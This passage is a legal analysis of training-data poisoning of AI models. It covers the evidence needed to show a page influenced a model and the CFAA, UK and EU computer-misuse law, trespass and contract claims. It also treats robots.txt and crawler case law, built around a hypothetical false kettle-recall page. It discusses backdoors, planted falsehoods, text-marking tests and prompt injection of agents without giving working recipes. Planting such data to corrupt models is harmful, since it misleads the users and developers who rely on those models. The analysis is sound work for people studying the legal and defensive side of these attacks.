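A page's presence in the training data is the easiest thing to prove for anyone who has that data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for exact matches with a model's answer, in about 4.5 seconds on average. It works for the Olmo models because their developer publishes the data. Exact matching misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that changing the names in computer code breaks the matches, so the tool no longer ranks the true source first for longer passages.

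A publisher without access to a model's training corpus can put hidden marks in its text and later test the model for signs of them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) presents such a test, which gives a false positive for 1% of models that did not train on the marked text. With a 7-billion-parameter model and an injection rate of 10%, the test detected the marks 73.4% of the time. A positive result was therefore 73.4 times as likely if the model had trained on the marked text as if it had not, which the paper classes as strong evidence.

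The probability that the accusation is true depends on both that ratio and the share of tested models that used the text. If only one in a thousand had used it, a positive result would raise the probability to about 7%. And if a thousand publishers each tested a model that had used none of their work, about ten would get a false match. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns of this problem with many claimants, and adds that the reliability of such tests changes sharply when few examples carry marks, as with a single kettle page. Marking text is also close to poisoning, since the publisher alters the text so that a model trained on it will behave in a detectable way.

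Influence is much harder to prove. Liu and colleagues caution that a match found by their tool does not show that the document caused the answer. Influence functions are meant to estimate what would change if one document were missing, without retraining the model, but the calculation takes too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does not use them for that reason and instead retrieves training text that resembles the output.

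A page's resemblance to a model's answer is weak evidence that the page influenced the model. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then tested methods for identifying which article supported each answer. Their best method put a correct source among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best standard search method. It therefore failed nearly half the time even with a complete list of a few thousand candidates, whereas a web corpus contains billions of documents.

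The methods also give conflicting results. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 of them on five tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) and found little agreement between methods that rely on different kinds of information. Each side in a lawsuit could choose the method that suited its case, so a court should ask why an expert chose one and what the others showed.

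A document can also influence a model's answer without containing the fact given in that answer. Matlin and colleagues describe research in which influential documents taught a model general associations between names and relations. They also discuss an attempt to reduce a model's toxicity by removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores, which lowered it by no more than a tenth. A high score is a reason to run an experiment, because the score alone doesn't show what removing the document would do.

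Current methods cannot prove that one ordinary page influenced a large commercial model. A claimant's best chance would be a distinctive falsehood that appeared nowhere else before training, such as an invented recall number. If the model repeated it with web search turned off, coincidence would be hard to believe. The woman's statement that a kettle catches fire is not distinctive enough for this test, because a model could have taken it from a copy or made it up.

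A claimant who proves that a page influenced a model can still fail to prove that it caused a loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a June 2025 ruling in a copyright case against Meta, in which the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had not developed evidence of market harm. The kettle's manufacturer would need to show that buyers saw the false answer and chose another brand because of it. Falling sales alone wouldn't show this, because a cheaper competitor, or people reading the woman's page themselves, could also have caused the drop.

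### Who holds the records

The developer has the corpus, the model and the logs of users' conversations with it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) explain in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a court may refuse a claimant access to such records until the claimant justifies the request, which the claimant needs access to do. Their examples come mostly from disputes about copyright and automated decisions, but a poisoning claim would depend on the same kinds of record.

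The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI shows how much work the search can take. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual computers to search its training data for their articles. After the Times had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results on one of the machines were deleted, and the two sides blamed each other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to confirm or deny individual facts about the data. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million of these requests. The court appears to have resolved the dispute with a search for web addresses and six-word sequences, which can miss paraphrases and copies on other sites. That would be a serious gap for the kettle's manufacturer, because anyone could have reworded the claim it is complaining about.

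The details of how a model was trained can also decide a legal case. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued in the United Kingdom over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Getty's main claim about training largely fell away because it could not show that the training took place there.

If the manufacturer sued the woman, it would also have difficulty getting the records, because they belong to a developer that is not a party to the case. Cen and colleagues note that the law gives non-parties more protection than parties against demands for evidence. When full access is too sensitive, they propose that courts accept substitutes such as supervised tests of the model or a limited set of logs. Here, the developer could search its corpus for the woman's page and count the conversations in which its chatbot mentioned a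 recall, without handing over the corpus or the conversations.

A developer that accuses a publisher has the records it needs, but the publisher has difficulty checking them. Criminal defendants have had this problem with TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties fought over access. A publisher charged with poisoning a model could likewise have to answer an analysis of training data that its own expert was not allowed to repeat.

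## Applying computer-misuse and property law

A developer that can prove the false recall notice changed its model must still show that the woman broke a law by publishing it. The nearest US federal offence is section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the CFAA. A person commits it by knowingly causing the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. Attempting or conspiring to do this is also a crime.

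Two of these elements are easy to satisfy. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, so a developer's servers qualify. "Information" covers the text of almost any web page, and the information need not be malicious. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) cites *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, in which a court applied the CFAA to signals that a cable company sent to its customers' computers to limit file sharing. Neither element distinguishes the man's kettle page from the woman's.

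The CFAA does not define "transmission". *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reports that courts have counted both messages sent over the internet and files carried on a USB stick as transmissions. In *United States v. Mitra*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose radio signals blocked communication among emergency workers. He sent those signals to the system he disrupted, whereas the woman with the kettle only put up a page.

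### Damage to a model

The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of information, data, programs or systems. The most useful interpretation comes from Judge Cook's opinion in *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union of North America* (2011), a federal appeals case about a labour dispute. After a home builder dismissed a worker, the union arranged thousands of calls and emails to the company's sales offices and three of its executives. Customers could not get through, and full inboxes kept staff from reading or sending business email.

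The statute doesn't define "impairment", "integrity" or "availability", so the court used dictionary definitions. It concluded that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use its data or system. The builder's claim could therefore go ahead. The case was at an early stage, so the court decided only that the builder's allegations, if true, would violate the statute.

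*Pulte* is less helpful to a developer than this broad definition suggests, because the builder's injury came from the volume of the messages, not their content, and a single kettle page doesn't slow anything down. The court contrasted the builder's case with one in which another court dismissed a woman's claim over unwanted text messages because she did not allege that they had stopped her from sending or receiving others.

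A developer would therefore have to argue that the page impaired the model's integrity, which Cook defined partly as an "uncorrupted condition" and "soundness". A backdoor fits this definition quite well, because it makes the model fail in a way its owner did not want.

A false fact is a harder case. Another of the court's definitions of integrity is an "original perfect state", and a model trained on the open web was never in that state. If one more false sentence impairs a model, the man's honest mistake damages it as much as the woman's lie does, and only his lack of intent protects him from liability. A court might also reasonably doubt that a small shift makes a model unsound, and the opinions that Graf and colleagues planted moved their largest model by only about three percentage points after instruction tuning.

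### Intent and authorisation

The trial judge in *Pulte* dismissed the claim partly because the builder never told the union that its messages were harming the computers. The appeals court considered this too strict, and required a "conscious purpose" of causing damage in the statutory sense but not perfect knowledge of the consequences. It found that purpose plausible given the union's choice of targets, its use of an automatic dialling service and its call to "fight back".

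A person who plants a backdoor plainly intends to cause damage, but the man with the kettle did not. The woman wants chatbots to give a false answer about one product. If a false answer counts as impaired integrity, she intends damage. If it doesn't, she intends to harm only the manufacturer's sales, which this offence does not cover. Two neighbouring offences, in section 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C), do not require intent to cause damage, but they apply only to someone who has intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

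In section 1030(a)(5)(A), "without authorization" describes the damage, not the access. In *Pulte*, the court rejected the builder's separate claim of unauthorised access because anyone may call a sales office or email an executive, just as anyone may visit an unprotected website. It still allowed the claim about damage. A developer could similarly argue that collecting public pages does not mean agreeing to have its model corrupted.

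The publisher could answer that the system did what its owner built it to do. Calo and colleagues describe *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but found no CFAA violation, because he had not bypassed any security measure. The decision is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, and a plaintiff could point out that the gambler did not alter the machine.

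### Penalties and private suits

A first offence under section 1030(a)(5)(A) carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of six listed harms, or would have caused one had an attempt succeeded:

1. Losses of at least $5,000 within a year
2. Actual or potential interference with someone's medical care
3. Physical injury
4. A threat to public health or safety
5. Damage to a computer that the federal government uses for justice, defence or national security
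6. Damage to ten or more protected computers within a year

If an offense meets none of these thresholds, the maximum sentence is one year. The statute sets this lesser penalty for "any other offense" under the same subsection, although Calo and colleagues write as if there were no liability below the thresholds.

A private plaintiff must have suffered damage or loss from a violation that involves one of the first five harms. If the only harm involved is the $5,000 loss, the plaintiff can recover only economic damages. The plaintiff must also sue within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage. The discovery date matters for poisoned pages because a developer may find a backdoor long after someone published the pages that caused it.

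"Loss" has its own definition, which includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or a system. Searching a corpus and retraining a model could easily cost more than $5,000. But loss is distinct from damage, and a developer whose staff find and delete a bad page before training has paid for the search but may have no impaired data or model. The wasted effort that MITRE includes in its entry on dataset erosion would then not be enough to establish the completed offence, although a prosecutor could still charge an attempt.

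The kettle's manufacturer has a weaker case. The definition covers lost revenue only when it results from an interruption of service, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer is still running. According to the law firm Cooley's commentary *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the Court's reasoning in *Van Buren v. United States* also suggests that private suits should be limited to hacking that causes "technological harms" to systems or data. Lost kettle sales aren't a harm of that kind.

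### Two analyses of poisoning

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) took their example from an experiment in which poisoning a healthcare dataset changed the doses for a tenth of the patients by 359%. They thought such an attack could "plausibly" violate the CFAA. Their best argument for a prosecutor was that the poisoned examples are code and that the attacker damaged the model by transmitting them. A prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the examples are code, because the statute also covers "information".

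They were less sure about systems that have an open-ended purpose or learn from users, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. For these they asked when innocuous inputs become malicious, and at what point a system counts as damaged. A dosage model has a correct output, so an expert can testify that poisoned data made it wrong. Most of what a general chatbot writes has no correct version to compare it with. Some factual claims do, such as whether a company recalled a kettle, so a planted false fact is easier to present as damage than a planted opinion.

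Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert were more definite two years later, in 2020. They compared eight kinds of attack and rated poisoning a likely violation of section 1030(a)(5)(A). They reasoned that the attacker's inputs are probably "code" or "commands", and that corrupting the system impairs its integrity or availability. They called this a *prima facie* violation, meaning one that holds unless the defendant has an answer to it.

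The same paper finds no violation in evasion, which means giving a finished model an input it misclassifies. In one example, researchers added harmless code from a video game to ransomware, and an antivirus program then classified the ransomware as safe. The attack destroyed no files and left the data as complete and usable as before.

When a chatbot retrieves the woman's page and repeats it, the user gets a wrong answer but the model stays the same, much as in evasion. On the paper's reasoning, the page could cause damage if a developer trained on it but probably not if a chatbot only retrieved it. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence, which is awkward because retrieval may mislead more people, and sooner.

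The paper also applies its idea of damage unevenly. It rates "reprogramming" a violation, giving the example of queries that made an image classifier count squares, but those queries didn't alter the stored model either. If misusing an unchanged model impairs its integrity, it is hard to see why fooling one does not. A lawyer should treat the paper's one-word ratings as arguments, particularly since the 2018 paper noted that judges had so far had little reason to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning. Both papers base their analysis on the wording of the statute and older kinds of computer crime.

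### From users' inputs to crawled pages

The 2020 rating is for attacks in which the attacker sends data to the system. Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed a paid service whose users send it queries under terms based on Google's. Their examples of poisoning are spam filters that learn from users' corrections and the chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations. But when someone publishes a page, the developer collects it, and this weakens three elements of the offence.

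Transmission is the most obvious of these elements. The woman could say that whoever ran the crawler caused the transmission by requesting her page. A prosecutor could reply that she knowingly uploaded the page to a server that sends it to anyone who asks, and that the statute does not expressly require the transmission to go directly to the damaged computer. Neither reply is absurd, but if uploading a page is enough, the transmission element does not exclude any publisher.

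The next dispute is over causation, because the damage must be a "result" of her conduct. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes the same difficulty with text that hijacks AI agents, where liability depends on "a causal chain running through the agent's autonomous decision-making". In training, the chain also includes the choices of the people who crawl, filter and train on the page.

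A victim's own action doesn't always break the chain of causation. If an attacker leaves an infected USB stick in a company's car park and an employee plugs it in, a court would probably still hold the attacker responsible, because the attacker counted on someone doing that. The comparison works reasonably well for a backdoor page that has no use except to be collected, but badly for the recall notice, because people can also find and believe the notice, and it can do its harm without an AI system.

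Authorisation is the third weakness. Calo and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that asks internet users to submit examples of behaviour and rate how risky each one is. Teenagers send in thousands of skateboarding pictures labelled as cautious behaviour. One of them, whose social media page is full of such pictures, then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers may have planted a hidden flaw in the lender's system or simply followed its badly designed rules. Calo and colleagues find the CFAA ambiguous here, even though the teenagers sent their pictures directly to the lender. The woman's position is stronger because she sent nothing to the developer, and it is stronger still if the developer's crawler lacked permission to take the page.

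The 2020 rating therefore doesn't apply to publishing in general. It fits best when an attacker chooses a collector and prepares data for it, as the buyer of expired domains does, even though the collector still pulls the data. Pages that pair a trigger with nonsense could support a charge if other evidence showed why someone wrote them. Under this offence, there is only a weak case over the woman's page and none over the man's.

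An attempt would be easier to prove, because the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that any model learned the backdoor, but would still have to prove purpose. Calo and colleagues raise a further problem with attempts that have no particular target, asking whether someone who defaces a stop sign to fool driverless cars "attempts" to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers. A page on the open web raises the same question, since any number of crawlers might visit it, or none.

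Calo and colleagues worry mainly that prosecutors would stretch the CFAA. A court that convicts the person who defaced the stop sign would find it hard to acquit someone who wears make-up to defeat facial recognition, since both change what a machine sees to mislead it. Physical danger doesn't reliably separate the two cases, because tricking a car may hurt nobody and a shoplifter can use the make-up to steal. Calo and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify the CFAA, which has no exception for research, and exempt research into the resilience of AI systems.

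The same worry applies to published pages. If courts read "damage" to cover any false output and "transmission" to cover any upload, only a satirist's state of mind would protect them from a federal charge. Free-speech law would limit such prosecutions, but a narrower reading of the statute would stop them earlier and with less burden on the accused.

### *Van Buren* and the access offences

Section 1030(a)(2), the CFAA's best-known offence, covers obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court interpreted it in 2021 in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had a valid login to a database of number plates and searched it in exchange for money, against his department's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the Court ruled for him by six votes to three.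 Under the Court's test, which it described as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, such as a forbidden folder, and not by using permitted information for a bad purpose.

The developer's crawler visits the publisher's computer, so the access offences fit the crawler's conduct more naturally than the publisher's. A bad motive for publishing doesn't change this, and after *Van Buren* a bad motive would not turn permitted access into a crime. That decision did not interpret section 1030(a)(5)(A), so it leaves the argument about damage open. An article in Lawfare argues that prompt injection can amount to unauthorised access when it bypasses a restriction written in code, but an ordinary false page doesn't bypass any such restriction.

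*Van Buren* also makes part of the 2020 analysis by Siva Kumar and colleagues out of date. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how companies had for years used the CFAA against people who broke their terms of service. In 2020, courts still disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms could count as exceeding authorised access, so Siva Kumar and colleagues listed poisoning as a "possible" access violation in regions that read the law broadly. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading.

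In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or a contract or policy can too. The Congressional Research Service thinks a rule putting a whole folder off limits might count, even without a password. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* predicts a narrow reading of the gate metaphor. The question hardly matters for someone who only publishes pages, because a developer's terms would first have to apply to that person.

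### Trespass, interference and contract

A developer or manufacturer that cannot use the CFAA may turn to state law. For harm to a server, the obvious claim is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property. The leading case is *Intel v. Hamidi*, which the California Supreme Court decided 4–3 in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel's computers kept working normally. The court ruled for Hamidi because the claim requires harm to the property itself or to the owner's use of it, not just annoyance at what a message says.

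Harm to the property is therefore the weakest element in a claim over poisoned text. A false recall notice takes up very little storage and doesn't slow the hardware. The developer is objecting to what the model learned from the text, much as Intel objected to what its staff read in the emails. The court also refused to count the time Intel's staff spent trying to block the emails as the necessary injury. The cost of cleaning a corpus would probably fail for the same reason, even though the CFAA counts similar costs as loss. The developer would also have to explain how the woman interfered with a server when its own crawler brought the text there. The ruling binds only California's courts, but many large AI developers are based there.

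Interference with business better describes what the woman wants to do to the manufacturer. The law varies by state, but the plaintiff generally needs a business relationship that was likely to continue or bring in money. The defendant must have known about the relationship and deliberately disrupted it by wrongful means, causing a loss. The manufacturer would have the most trouble proving the relationship. Unidentified people who might have bought a kettle usually don't count, so its case would be stronger if a shop had cancelled an order after a chatbot reported the recall. The claim would be even harder for a developer to prove, because few users are likely to cancel a subscription over one wrong answer about a kettle.

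A manufacturer can also sue for trade libel over a false claim about its product, regardless of how the claim reached its audience. This would be its most natural suit, subject to the law's protections for speech. Prosecutors may also have an alternative in wire fraud, a federal offence that covers schemes to deprive someone of money or property by deception. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected prosecutors to add it to a CFAA charge against someone who fooled a bank's cheque reader. Wire fraud would fit a swindler who poisons a model to obtain payments better than someone who only wants to spread a rumour.

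A claim for breach of terms of service has a more basic weakness, since the publisher usually has no agreement with the developer. Someone who feeds bad corrections to a chatbot through an account has accepted the service's terms and may have broken them. The woman does not accept the developer's terms by writing on her own site. Even if she has a chatbot account, its terms mainly govern how she uses that service. A person who posts false text on a blog or an encyclopedia may break that site's rules, but the site's owner, not the developer, would normally have the claim.

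Contracts are more useful between a developer and those who supply its data. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, from a British law firm, advises businesses that buy AI systems to demand warranties of data integrity, rights to audit, and clear terms on who pays if a system causes harm. Such terms let a buyer sue the seller without finding the person who wrote a page or proving that person's intent, but they don't help a developer that crawled the page itself.

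### Offences in Britain and Europe

A page's author and the people who collect it may be in different countries, so more than one country's law may be relevant. The British offence closest to poisoning is in section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In Europe, the main international instruments are the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, and EU Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems. Calo and colleagues mention only the Budapest Convention's offence of illegal access, but its offences of data and system interference are closer to poisoning, and neither requires the offender to have accessed the computer.

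| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Causing a transmission | Knowledge of the transmission and intent to cause damage | Impaired integrity or availability |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, with intent to impair or recklessness | None need occur |
| Budapest Convention, article 4 | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data without right | Intent | A change to data; countries may require serious harm |
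| Budapest Convention, article 5 | Inputting, transmitting or altering data without right, among other acts | Intent | Serious hindering of a computer system |
| Directive 2013/40, article 4 | Much the same as Budapest article 5 | Intent | Serious hindering or interruption of a system |
| Directive 2013/40, article 5 | Much the same as Budapest article 4 | Intent | A change to data or loss of access to it |

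The British offence is the broadest of these and probably the easiest to apply to poisoning. It doesn't mention transmission, and it covers causing an act as well as doing one, so a prosecutor could argue that the publisher caused the crawler to bring in the text. The intended harm may be to the "reliability" of data, which fits a corpus full of planted falsehoods better than "integrity" does. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the lack of a specific target is no obstacle. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, so the section could in principle reach a site owner who publishes broken code for bots without caring whether anyone trains on it.

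A British prosecution would be weakest on the requirement that the act be unauthorised, because publishing on one's own site is authorised, and so is the developer's decision to crawl it. The most helpful precedent for a prosecutor is *DPP v Lennon*, a 2006 High Court decision about a teenager who sent some five million emails to a former employer. The court held that the owner of an email system consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a developer likewise consents to collecting ordinary pages, including mistaken ones, but not pages written to corrupt its model. This argument is stronger for a page that only bots can see than for a recall notice addressed to everyone. The analogy is imperfect, however, because Lennon chose to send his emails to the company, whereas a developer chooses what to crawl.

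Article 4 of the Budapest Convention is hard to apply to a new page, because the page adds to a corpus without changing anything already there. The convention's explanatory report describes alteration as the modification of existing data. A prosecutor would have to treat the model's parameters as the altered data, although the developer's own software altered them. Article 5 does cover inputting data, but only if the result seriously hinders the system. An untriggered backdoor does not meet that test, and neither does a chatbot's error about one product, because the system still works in both cases.

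The EU directive has similar gaps. It defines conduct "without right" as conduct that the owner or another right holder has not authorised or that national law does not permit, so the same argument about consent arises in each member state. Member states may also leave minor cases unpunished. Because the directive only requires member states to have such offences, a prosecutor in France or Germany would charge the publisher under national law, which can go further than the directive.

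## Deciding whether the crawler had permission

A developer that accuses a publisher of poisoning may have collected the page after the site's owner asked crawlers to stay away. Owners usually make this request in robots.txt. The following example asks the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave a whole site alone:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers, and the slash in the third covers every page. The file doesn't mention OAI-SearchBot, so OpenAI may still fetch pages for its search. It doesn't mention Common Crawl's crawler either, so a page could still reach both companies through a public archive.

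A crawler can read this file and ignore it, or never read it at all, and the server will still deliver the pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the format's specification in 2022. The specification describes the rules as requests, not a form of access authorisation. By contrast, a server that uses a password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) withholds the page until the visitor enters the password or passes the test.

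Suppose the woman who posted the false kettle recall had put these three lines on her site, and a developer trained on her page anyway. If the developer complained about the false content, she would say it shouldn't have taken the page. The developer would reply that telling crawlers to keep out doesn't warn them that the text is false. The main lawsuits over crawling don't settle this dispute, because in each of them a website or platform is suing a collector or the maker of a collecting tool. But they help show how wrongful the taking was, which affects what a developer can fairly demand afterwards.

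### Requests and locks in US copyright law

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that ignoring robots.txt also broke section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). That section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does so if it ordinarily requires visitors to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

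Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (reported in MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access*, 2025). He explained that a crawler can reach the pages simply by "impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in Sookman, *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, 2025).

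Ziff Davis then tried to add more serious allegations. It said that OpenAI had publicly encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured the crawler to bypass it. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, three days after his first ruling, Stein (2025) assumed for the sake of argument that the allegations were true and still rejected the new claim as futile. The file has an effect only if a crawler's maker chooses to obey it, and he held that this is so even if reputable companies usually do.

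The ruling interprets one section of one statute, and other courts can disagree with it. The ruling also doesn't make everything OpenAI did with the pages lawful. According to MLex, Ziff Davis's claims about contributory infringement and the removal of copyright information survived.

Two lawsuits against SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping search results, concern a technical barrier called SearchGuard. Google uses it to keep automated visitors out of its search results with CAPTCHAs and other tests. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool evades SearchGuard by imitating human behaviour, and that Perplexity, an AI search company, used the tool to obtain Reddit posts from Google's results.

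Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that a federal district court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. The court rejected the defendants' argument that a measure can't control access to text that any human visitor may read. It compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door only to residents. It also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries. A page that anyone may read can therefore still be legally closed to crawlers if a system screens its visitors.

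Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* reports that she permanently rejected the claims about results with no copyrighted content. Google could try again over material such as licensed images if it showed that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them. Its second attempt failed in November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the judge did not declare scraping lawful and gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again or lose the case for good.

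The court in Reddit's case said the outcomes differed because Reddit's complaint was more detailed than Google's. Google had said little more than that it held licences, while Reddit described terms that restricted the use of its content and required protection against unauthorised access. A woman who put a CAPTCHA in front of her own writing would avoid this problem because she owns the copyright. She might still fail, because a statement that a kettle has been recalled may be too short and factual for copyright to protect. The disputed excerpts in Reddit's case were several sentences long.

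### Public pages and computer-misuse law

Collecting a public page against its owner's wishes is probably not a federal computer crime, at least in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit appeals court. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a case about a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, that court held that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

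hiQ lost in the end for a different reason. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that a trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement because of its scraping and its use of fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment, agreed by both sides, for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. A site owner who wants to copy LinkedIn's success has to show that the collector accepted some terms. This is easier against a company that opened accounts than against a crawler that only read open pages.

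A refusal addressed to one company can have more force than a file addressed to all crawlers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Users had shared their passwords with Power Ventures, but Facebook could still revoke the company's access. The case involved accounts that required a login, so a letter about a page open to anyone would not necessarily have the same effect.

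AI agents also make it harder to decide who visited a site. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

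The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, that the assistant is a tool, and that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. It concluded that, on these facts, the user had accessed the store. The court also feared that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had filed a brief supporting the interpretation the court adopted and praised the result.

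The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the visitor. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges left tort claims open.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's renewed attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

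A poisoned page may harm developers and users differently. A developer that runs a training crawler despite a site's refusal receives the bad data itself. An agent's developer may also know that a site refuses agents, but the user gets the false information or loses money, and may never have seen the refusal. A publisher who wants to punish the developer for ignoring the refusal would then hurt the user instead.

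### Machine-readable refusals in Europe

European copyright law gives a refusal more direct legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the right holder has expressly reserved that use. For material online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to reserve it. A company that copies a work despite a valid reservation can't rely on Article 4 and may infringe copyright. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations, and right holders can't opt out of it.

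The directive doesn't specify a format, so courts have had to decide what counts as a reservation. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-400M image list, for downloading one of his photographs while preparing a larger dataset. A picture agency displayed the photograph on its website, where terms written in ordinary English prohibited automated programs. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that software might be able to read such terms well enough to make them a valid reservation.

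Hamburg's higher court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but it took a stricter view of the terms than the lower court. It did not accept that they were machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The date matters because current language models can interpret sentences that a 2021 crawler could not, so the same wording might be a valid reservation against a company that collects the page today.

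A machine-readable opt-out can still be too narrow. DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service, in Amsterdam. The publishers' robots.txt files excluded several named AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but in October 2024 the court found that this was not a valid reservation of rights against HowardsHome. A publisher that lists only the best-known crawlers may not have reserved its rights against others.

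The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to obey robots.txt. A European developer would therefore find it harder than an American one to dismiss the file as a mere request. But a reservation belongs to the copyright holder and restricts copying. The directive gives the copyright holder a claim against anyone who copies the work despite the reservation, but it doesn't give them a right to corrupt the copier's model.

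### Standard preferences and the open web

Robots.txt sets rules by crawler rather than by use, so it works poorly against a crawler that collects pages for both search and training. The IETF's AI Preferences working group is developing signals that would let publishers object in robots.txt to particular uses, such as training a model or generating answers. A second group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way to identify bots cryptographically, so that a site could check which company sent them.

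Tori Noble of EFF objects to both efforts in a June 2026 post republished by Techdirt. She argues that journalists, researchers and archivists also use crawlers, and that publishers' signals could become legally binding in some countries. She considers identification more dangerous because a site that admits only approved bots could exclude competitors, dissidents or anyone who can't pay. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can strain a site or even take it offline, but thinks the remedy should not give site owners a veto over lawful uses.

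Her objection is stronger against Web Bot Auth than against preference signals, because identification helps a site enforce a block, whereas a crawler can ignore a signal that no law supports. Standard signals would also help in disputes about poisoning. An owner who blocks GPTBot might only want less traffic, but a signal against training would leave a developer less room to claim that it had misunderstood.

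### The argument that scraping is trespass

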